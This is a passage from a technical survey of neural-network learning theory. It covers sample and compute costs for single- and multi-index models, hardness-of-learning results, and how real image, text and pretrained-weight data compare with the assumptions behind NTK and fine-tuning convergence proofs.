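The last term is a harmonic of degree 1, the easiest kind to learn from. Its coefficient varies with r and is close to zero on average. If each example is weighted by r²/(d + 2) − 1, the average of label times input points towards u. A learner that discards the length loses this signal, even though the length alone contains no information about u and typically varies by less than 1% for d = 10,000. For a generative exponent p above 1, discarding the length leaves the number of samples at about d^(p/2) but raises the computing time from about d^(p/2+1) to at least d^p. With p = 4 and d = 1,000, the increase is from about 10⁹ to at least 10¹² steps, ignoring constants.

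Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023), in *On Single Index Models Beyond Gaussian Data*, obtain the same dependence on d for online gradient descent as in the Gaussian case, with k now defined by polynomials suited to the input distribution. Their result on the shape of the average loss requires a finite fourth moment for the input's length and a fairly regular g, so the inputs need not be sub-Gaussian. Their theorem on training also requires moment bounds on the gradients.

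However, a typical random start may no longer be good enough. For Gaussian inputs and g = h₄, the average loss falls steadily as q rises from zero, like 1 − q⁴. For uniform inputs on the sphere and the corresponding polynomial of degree 4, q⁴ becomes roughly

q⁴ − 6q²/d + 3/d².

The extra terms are negligible for large q but matter when q is about 1/√d. They create a local minimum of the loss at q = 0, and gradient flow converges to it from every start with |q| below 1.73/√d. In high dimensions, only about 8% of random starts fall outside this range. This percentage hardly depends on d, so repeating the training a fixed number of times solves the problem.

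### Several hidden directions

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz, 2026) extends the theory of Joshi and colleagues to labels that depend on a fixed number of hidden directions. The inputs must again be spherically symmetric, and the learner must know how the label depends on the input's projections onto those directions.

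With several directions, the order in which one learns them matters. Take perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and u₃, let zᵢ be the sign of uᵢ·x, and let

y = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃.

Learning all three directions at once requires about d^1.5 samples, because they occur together only in a product of three factors. But u₁ can be found from the first term with about d samples. Multiplying the label by z₁ then gives 1 + z₂z₃, and finding the other two directions from this product of two factors also takes about d samples. For d = 10,000, learning in these two stages reduces the number of samples from a million to 10,000, ignoring constants.

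Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz construct algorithms that learn the directions in stages and come close to their lower bounds on samples and computing time. As with one direction, the order that needs the fewest samples may differ from the order that takes the least time. The algorithms compute singular vectors of large matrices, so the theorems do not show that gradient descent on a neural network would find the directions as efficiently.

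### Unequal variances

Braun and colleagues keep the inputs Gaussian but let the variance differ between directions. They train a single ReLU unit by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without fixing the length of its weight vector. Let D be the total variance of the inputs divided by their variance along u, and let q₀ be the initial overlap, measured after rescaling the inputs to equal variance. The number of samples needed to reach a constant overlap is slightly more than

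- D for k = 1;
- D·(log q₀)² for k = 2;
- D/q₀^(2(k−2)) for k ≥ 3.

With equal variances, D is d and q₀ is about 1/√d, so the sample count is again d^(k−1). Suppose instead that d = 10,000, with ten coordinates of variance 1 and the rest of variance 0.01, for a total variance of about 110. If u is one of the ten strong coordinates, D is 110 and q₀ is about 1/√110. For k = 3, about 12,000 samples are then enough, ignoring constants, compared with 100 million under equal variances. If u is one of the weak coordinates, D is about 11,000, q₀ is about 0.0095, and the count rises to about 120 million. Unequal variances therefore help only if the label depends on a direction in which the inputs vary a lot.

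The theorem assumes that the largest variance is 1, that the variance along u does not vanish as d grows, that q₀ is positive, and that the Hermite coefficients of g satisfy a sign condition. The unit can be trained without knowing the variances. Braun and colleagues cite an earlier result that gradient descent with weight vectors of fixed length can fail on such inputs unless it takes the variances into account. Their lower bound has a smaller power of d for large k, so the count may not be the best possible.

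### Inputs without symmetry

When the inputs are neither symmetric nor exactly Gaussian, the average loss depends on more than the overlap. Bruna and colleagues treat this loss as a perturbation of the Gaussian loss. They assume that the inputs are sub-Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and that every two-dimensional projection lies within a Wasserstein distance of order 1/√d of a Gaussian. They also require g to be smooth, with an information exponent of at most 2.

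The perturbation changes the slope of the loss by about 1/√d, up to logarithms. At initialisation, the slope for Gaussian data is of order q^(k−1), which is 1/√d for k = 2 but only 1/d for k = 3. The perturbation can therefore hide the signal completely when k = 3, which explains the limit on k.

Even for k = 2, the initial overlap must exceed its typical value by a factor of order √(log d). A random start does so with probability about d^(−κ), for some unspecified constant κ. Training from such a start takes about d·(log d)² samples, but finding one may take d^κ attempts. Bruna and colleagues could not determine whether these repeated attempts are necessary or an artefact of the proof.

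Many distributions fail the condition on two-dimensional projections. For vectors with independent coordinates, a projection is close to Gaussian only if it combines many coordinates. This is why u = (1, 0, …, 0) made the labels useless in the example with random signs. If u is random, it almost certainly combines many coordinates. Bruna and colleagues argue that gradient descent should then succeed for k = 2, but their argument relies on an unproved conjecture that w never comes close to a direction with only a few large coordinates during training.

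### Arbitrary inputs and the hardness of learning

These results rely on strong assumptions about the inputs, and complexity theory suggests that some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. Here, learning an unknown network means finding, in polynomial time, any function that accurately predicts its outputs on new inputs.

Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, showed that every target function in a certain well-behaved class has input distributions that make it difficult for gradient-based methods to learn. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, ruled out an efficient algorithm that learns most target networks with random weights under every input distribution.

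Sub-Gaussian inputs do not guarantee efficient learning. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, cite a proof that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn even from uniformly random bits, which become random signs after shifting and rescaling. The convergence theorem with width N^1.25 still applies to random signs and guarantees zero training error, but the trained network may predict no better than chance on new inputs.

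Efficient algorithms can learn networks with one hidden layer from exactly Gaussian inputs if the target's weight matrix has no very small singular values. Daniely and colleagues prove that this does not extend to networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU at the output. These are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs even after a little Gaussian noise is added to all the target's weights to rule out specially constructed cases. Networks with one hidden layer are also hard to learn when each input coordinate is 0 with probability 1/√d and 1 otherwise, even after noise is added to the weights and the inputs. These results do not apply to single-index models, which have only one hidden direction and a fixed link function. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) proves hardness with Gaussian inputs for networks with as few as d^ε hidden units, for any fixed ε > 0, but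 this number still grows with d.

Daniely and colleagues assume in their proofs that, for every s > 1, there is a local pseudorandom generator that stretches n random bits into n^s bits. The generator computes each output bit from a fixed number of input bits, and no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish its output from truly random bits with an advantage above one third.

The argument turns each output bit into a training example. The input encodes which of the n bits the generator used for that output bit, and the label is the output bit itself. If the output bits come from the generator, a small network computes all the labels, so an efficient learner could predict labels it has not seen. If they are random, no learner can predict unseen labels better than chance. An efficient learner could therefore distinguish the two cases, which contradicts the assumption.

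This assumption could hold even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time, is false. Recovering the n original bits is a problem of the same kind as 3-SAT, so a subexponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT could speed up attacks on the generators. But the assumption rules out only polynomial-time attacks, so it allows an attack that takes 2^√n steps, or about 10³⁰ for n = 10,000. The 2020 result on random weights assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute random logic formulas, which could also hold if the hypothesis is false.

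Daniely and colleagues' evidence for the generators includes a specific candidate that had resisted all attacks known in 2023. A polynomial-time attack would invalidate their proofs but would not by itself give an efficient way to learn networks.

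## Real data and pretrained weights compared with the assumptions

In practice, the dataset is fixed and the starting weights come from a software library or earlier training. No test can confirm that the data or weights came from the distributions the theorems assume, but anyone can measure the quantities in the starting condition.

### What a finite sample can show

No finite sample can show that a distribution is sub-Gaussian. Suppose one input in a million comes from a distribution with infinite variance and the rest are uniform on the sphere. A sample of 10,000 then has a 99% chance of containing only points from the sphere, with no sign of the heavy tail. An image set cannot refute the assumption either, because it has only one dimension d and its bounded pixel values always satisfy the definition with some constant, so the important question is how large that constant is.

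If we treat the dataset itself as a distribution, we can compute a lower bound on its sub-Gaussian norm. The mean squared projection of the data on its strongest direction is ‖X‖²/N, so the sub-Gaussian norm is at least 1.20·‖X‖/√N. For comparison, uniform points on the sphere have a sub-Gaussian norm of at most 1.63.

The more useful measurements are ‖X‖, the smallest distance between two inputs, and s₀. ‖X‖ is quick to compute, and finding the smallest distance takes about 1.8 billion comparisons for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. Computing s₀ requires the smallest eigenvalue of a 60,000 by 60,000 matrix, which takes up 29 gigabytes in double precision. Single precision is too coarse, because the largest eigenvalue of HHᵀ is of order 10,000·m and rounding errors could hide a smallest eigenvalue below about 0.001·m. A subset of the data gives only an upper bound on s₀, since adding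 inputs cannot raise it.

### Images and text

Image data have a large mean. On a scale from 0 to 1, MNIST pixels have a mean of 0.131 and a standard deviation of 0.308, so at least 15% of the average squared length lies along the direction of a uniformly grey image. For CIFAR-10, whose colour channels have means between 0.45 and 0.49 and standard deviations near 0.25, the share is about 78%. If we scale the inputs to an average squared length of d, ‖X‖² is at least 120·N for MNIST and 2,400·N for CIFAR-10. Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all directions would give 1.2·N and 1.6·N. Compared with these Gaussian inputs, the image data raise the width required by Polaczyk and Cyranka's condition by factors of about 30 and 250, if s₀ stays the same.

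Subtracting the mean from MNIST images and rescaling them still leaves ‖X‖² at about 75·N, because the first principal component carries about a tenth of the remaining variance. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, also found that the covariance of centred MNIST images has a few eigenvalues much larger than the rest.

Image sets also contain near-duplicates, which make s₀ small. Barz and Denzler (2020) found in *Do We Train on Test Data?* that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's have duplicates in the training set. There are presumably such pairs within the training sets too.

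Even without duplicates, images lie closer together than their number of pixels suggests. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope et al., 2021) uses distances between neighbouring images to estimate a dimension of roughly 7 to 13 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. A curved 13-dimensional surface can extend in many linear directions, so a low intrinsic dimension need not make the sub-Gaussian norm large. But it does bring the closest pair among N images nearer, to a relative distance of order N^(−2/13), or about 0.18 for 60,000 images.

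Text is further from the assumptions. If each word is a vector with a single non-zero coordinate, the inputs are randomly chosen coordinate vectors, as in the earlier example, except that some are much more common than others. "The" accounts for about one word in twenty of English text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this makes ‖X‖² about 2,500·N and the sub-Gaussian norm at least 128. Repeated words are also identical inputs, and different words can follow them, so a network that predicts the next word from the current one alone cannot reach zero error. Language models take all the preceding text as input, which makes most inputs distinct. But two documents with the same opening words can continue differently, so some error remains at any width.

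### The tails of learned features

Tail measurements matter most when someone trains a new network on the outputs of an existing one, because those outputs are then the inputs X. Okudo and Kobayashi, whose theorem on linear classifiers allows sub-Weibull noise, trained small networks with three convolutional layers on four image sets and recorded the intermediate outputs, or features, for the test images. For each feature, they subtracted the mean, took the largest 5% of the absolute values and fitted a tail of the form exp(−(a·u^ν + b)). The exponent ν should be 2 for a Gaussian distribution and 1 for an exponential one.

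| Data | Mean estimate of ν | Variance across features |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.04 | 0.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.47 | 0.73 |
| Gaussian control | 1.62 | 0.24 |
| Exponential control | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The Gaussian control scores 1.62 instead of 2 because, as Okudo and Kobayashi explain, the formula for the tail is not accurate enough in the range that the sample covers. The right baseline for the image features is therefore 1.62. Against that baseline, three of the four sets have roughly exponential tails, while Fashion-MNIST is close to the Gaussian control.

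Part of the difference may come from the ReLU. If a unit receives an exactly Gaussian input but is active on only 7% of the images, the same fit gives ν of roughly 1.2, because a Gaussian tail looks almost exponential just above a high threshold. The measurements also cover single features, whereas the sub-Gaussian norm involves every direction. Even if the tails are exponential, they do little harm to the estimates of ‖X‖ and λ, as the section on sub-Gaussian inputs showed. The large means and near-duplicates are a more serious problem.

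### Replacing real inputs with Gaussian ones

Another way to test the assumptions is to replace real inputs with Gaussian vectors that have the same covariance and see whether the results change. Barbier and colleagues did this for prediction error. They reduced the MNIST images to 12 by 12 pixels, centred them, and generated noisy labels from a random network with one hidden layer. They trained a network of the same shape by sampling from the distribution of weights that fit the data, instead of by gradient descent. Their formula for Gaussian inputs predicted the error on new images well, except when there were few training examples. They attribute the exception to the few very large eigenvalues, which their formula ignores.

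With real labels, replacing real inputs with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance can change a classifier's accuracy. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, found a substantial difference when they trained linear classifiers to separate the MNIST digits 3 and 6 from 4 and 7. According to their theory, a classifier's score on a new input is approximately the input's projection on the average trained weight vector, plus independent Gaussian noise. The score is therefore Gaussian only if that projection is. The theory relies on a conjectured extension of a theorem about Gaussian data, but its predictions matched the MNIST results.

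The two results are compatible. A random network computes labels from projections of the data onto random directions, and these projections are nearly Gaussian. A classifier of real digits is trained to find a direction that separates the groups, and the data tend to form two clusters along such a direction.

Whether the substitution works also depends on the loss function. For linear regression with the squared loss, Yaakoubi and colleagues show that it can predict the error correctly even when the scores are not Gaussian. In a simulation with 50 examples of 30 independent two-peaked features, it worked for the squared loss but failed when they mixed in the absolute error. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) studies the substitution for generalised linear models on images from a generative model, and remarks that real datasets are almost never Gaussian.

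These tests measure prediction error, so a match is weak evidence that the starting condition holds. Gaussian substitutes with the same mean and covariance as the real data have nearly the same ‖X‖, but not the same smallest distance between inputs. If CIFAR-10 contains two copies of an image, s₀ is zero, whereas its Gaussian substitute almost surely contains no duplicates.

### What the software libraries draw

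The documentation of three widely used libraries gives these defaults for a fully connected layer with p inputs and q outputs:

| Library | Weights | Variance | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Uniform between −1/√p and 1/√p | 1/(3p) | Same distribution as the weights |
| Keras | Uniform between −√(6/(p+q)) and √(6/(p+q)) | 2/(p+q) | Zero |
| Flax | Gaussian, cut off at two standard deviations | 1/p | Zero |

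Only Flax comes close to LeCun initialisation. The uniform shape matters little, for the reasons given in the section on light-tailed weights, but the differences in variance matter. PyTorch's variance is a third of LeCun's. Ignoring biases, this reduces s₀² to a third and triples the width that the starting conditions require.

The Keras default has a larger effect. For the first layer, p = d and q = m, so the variance of W's entries shrinks as the network gets wider. The average diagonal entry of HHᵀ is then about dm/(d + m), so s₀² stays below about d at every width. The simpler starting condition requires s₀² to exceed 2·‖X‖·‖r₀‖. With labels of ±1, that product is at least about 2·√(N·max(N, d)), which is larger than d unless d exceeds 4N. For 10,000 inputs of dimension 100, the condition therefore fails at any width, and so does Polaczyk and Cyranka's stricter one.

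Keras networks can still train, but theorems about weights that barely move do not describe their training. Each hidden unit contributes an amount of order 1/m to the output, instead of 1/√m as with LeCun initialisation. To fit the labels, the weights therefore have to change by a fraction of their starting size that does not shrink as m grows.

### Weights from earlier training

Fine-tuning starts from weights already trained on other data, so the probability step of the proofs fails. The rows of W are no longer independent draws, and the matrix Chernoff inequality requires a sum of independent terms. This is a problem even if the new inputs are independent of the earlier training data. The step also assumes that W is independent of X, which is false if the two datasets overlap or are related.

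The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) divides a lazy-training proof into three claims. The first is that the kernel is well conditioned at the start, and the standard proofs use the distribution of the weights mainly to establish this claim. For a given pretrained network, one can measure the kernel's conditioning instead, and the rest of the argument does not need random weights.

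The argument behind the simpler starting condition extends to any smooth network. Let k₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK at the start, and suppose that moving the weights by a distance ℓ changes the matrix of gradients by at most L·ℓ in operator norm. Gradient flow then reaches zero training error if

k₀ > 2·L·‖r₀‖.

For a small dataset, k₀ and ‖r₀‖ are easy to compute. L is much harder, because it must hold for all weights within a distance √k₀/L of the start. Pretraining can help by reducing the initial error ‖r₀‖. If the pretrained network's errors are a tenth as large as a random network's, the condition allows k₀ to be ten times smaller.

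Freezing the pretrained network and training a new, randomly initialised network on its outputs avoids the problem. The new network's initial weights are independent of those outputs, so the theorems for fixed inputs apply with the outputs in place of X.

### Heavy-tailed spectra

Trained weight matrices also differ from random ones in their spectra, the distributions of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) reviews evidence that these spectra are heavy-tailed in modern networks although the individual weights are not. The large eigenvalues come from correlations between the weights, so a trained matrix is unlike a matrix of independent α-stable weights, which are individually heavy-tailed.

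One explanation for the heavy tail is that the network inherits it from the covariance of its data. Hodgkinson and colleagues object that different architectures trained on the same data should then have similar spectra, and they do not. Another explanation relies on random fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent near the edge of stability, but this would make the weights themselves heavy-tailed. Hodgkinson and colleagues instead attribute the heavy tail to three factors: correlations in the data, less randomness late in training, and structure that restricts the eigenvectors. Their model assumes the form of the distribution of trained matrices rather than deriving it from gradient descent.

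It is also uncertain whether the tails follow power laws. Hodgkinson and colleagues note that log-normal distributions and power laws with an exponential cut-off can look the same in data, and that the cut-off version can fit weight matrices better. A matrix with 768 rows and columns has only 768 eigenvalues, with few of them in the tail, which may be too few to settle the question.

The lower end of the NTK's spectrum matters more for convergence. Hodgkinson and colleagues computed the NTK on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for three convolutional networks, before and after training. They fitted the density of eigenvalues near zero with an inverse Gamma law, which falls like exp(−β/x) as x approaches zero, for some constant β. If this law held for every N with the same β, the smallest of N eigenvalues would typically be about β/log N, so it would shrink only slowly as the dataset grows. But a fit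 to a histogram cannot rule out a single much smaller eigenvalue, such as one caused by a duplicate image.

### Does fine-tuning behave like a kernel method?

If the weights hardly move during fine-tuning, the pretrained network's NTK should predict the result. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 tasks, a predictor using the initial kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning. With 16 examples per class, the kernel predictor was 88.3% accurate at classifying film reviews, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. At sorting questions into six types, it was 56.0% accurate, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning.

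Fine-tuning may not follow the kernel even when the kernel predicts well, so they also measured how far the network departs from its linear approximation and how much the kernel changes. Eight tasks consistently passed both tests. They acknowledge choosing the thresholds by hand, and the thresholds were lenient. The linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries only had to be below 2.

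The wording of the task greatly affected how closely the kernel matched fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues added a phrase such as "It was [great/terrible]" to a review, so that the model could classify it by filling in a missing word, as in pretraining. On tasks where the kernel came within three percentage points of fine-tuning with such a prompt, the gap without one was up to 16 points. Their proof of kernel behaviour in infinitely wide pretrained networks similarly requires the initial error signal on the new task to vanish as the width grows, which amounts to a small ‖r₀‖. A network with a new, random output layer cannot meet this requirement.

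Gaussian weights reappear in LoRA, which freezes each pretrained matrix and trains only a low-rank correction BA. In the version that Malladi and colleagues analyse, B starts with Gaussian entries and A with zeros. Since B is independent of the data, they can prove that if the rank is large enough, then with high probability every kernel entry is close to its value under full fine-tuning. However, small errors in all N² entries can change the smallest eigenvalue by a large factor.

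Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, computed the NTK of RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA on 32 random training examples before fine-tuning. Its smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. That eigenvalue cannot be larger for the full training set, so a starting condition based on k₀ is unlikely to hold. The small eigenvalue also makes the paper's upper bound on the training error nearly useless, because when the eigenvalue is zero, the bound equals the error of a model that always predicts zero.

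They instead use the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding 0.0001 to both. Across four datasets, tasks with a larger condition number tended to have a higher loss. Within one dataset, the condition number predicted little. On IMDb film reviews, two choices of layers gave condition numbers of 179 and 5,899 but accuracies of 89.56% and 89.50%.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also keep fine-tuning close to linear by penalising the distance from the pretrained weights. On the film-review task SST-2, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 50 reduced the gap between the outputs of the network and its linear approximation from 3.3 to 1.7, but accuracy fell from 93.0% to 89.3%. Their bound on this gap grows in proportion to the training time, so it is of little use for long runs. A constant penalty also generally prevents the training error from reaching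 zero.

Other recent support for the kernel view is mostly experimental. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that the linear approximation has only empirical support for pretrained language models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) splits the kernel by position in the text and proves that each position's kernel is low-dimensional. This would help explain small eigenvalues if only a few positions contribute.

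*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the initial and later kernels. Cosine similarity is insensitive to small eigenvalues, so it can stay this high even if training removes every small eigenvalue that a convergence proof relies on. For example, if a kernel on 100 examples has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, setting all 99 to zero still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995.
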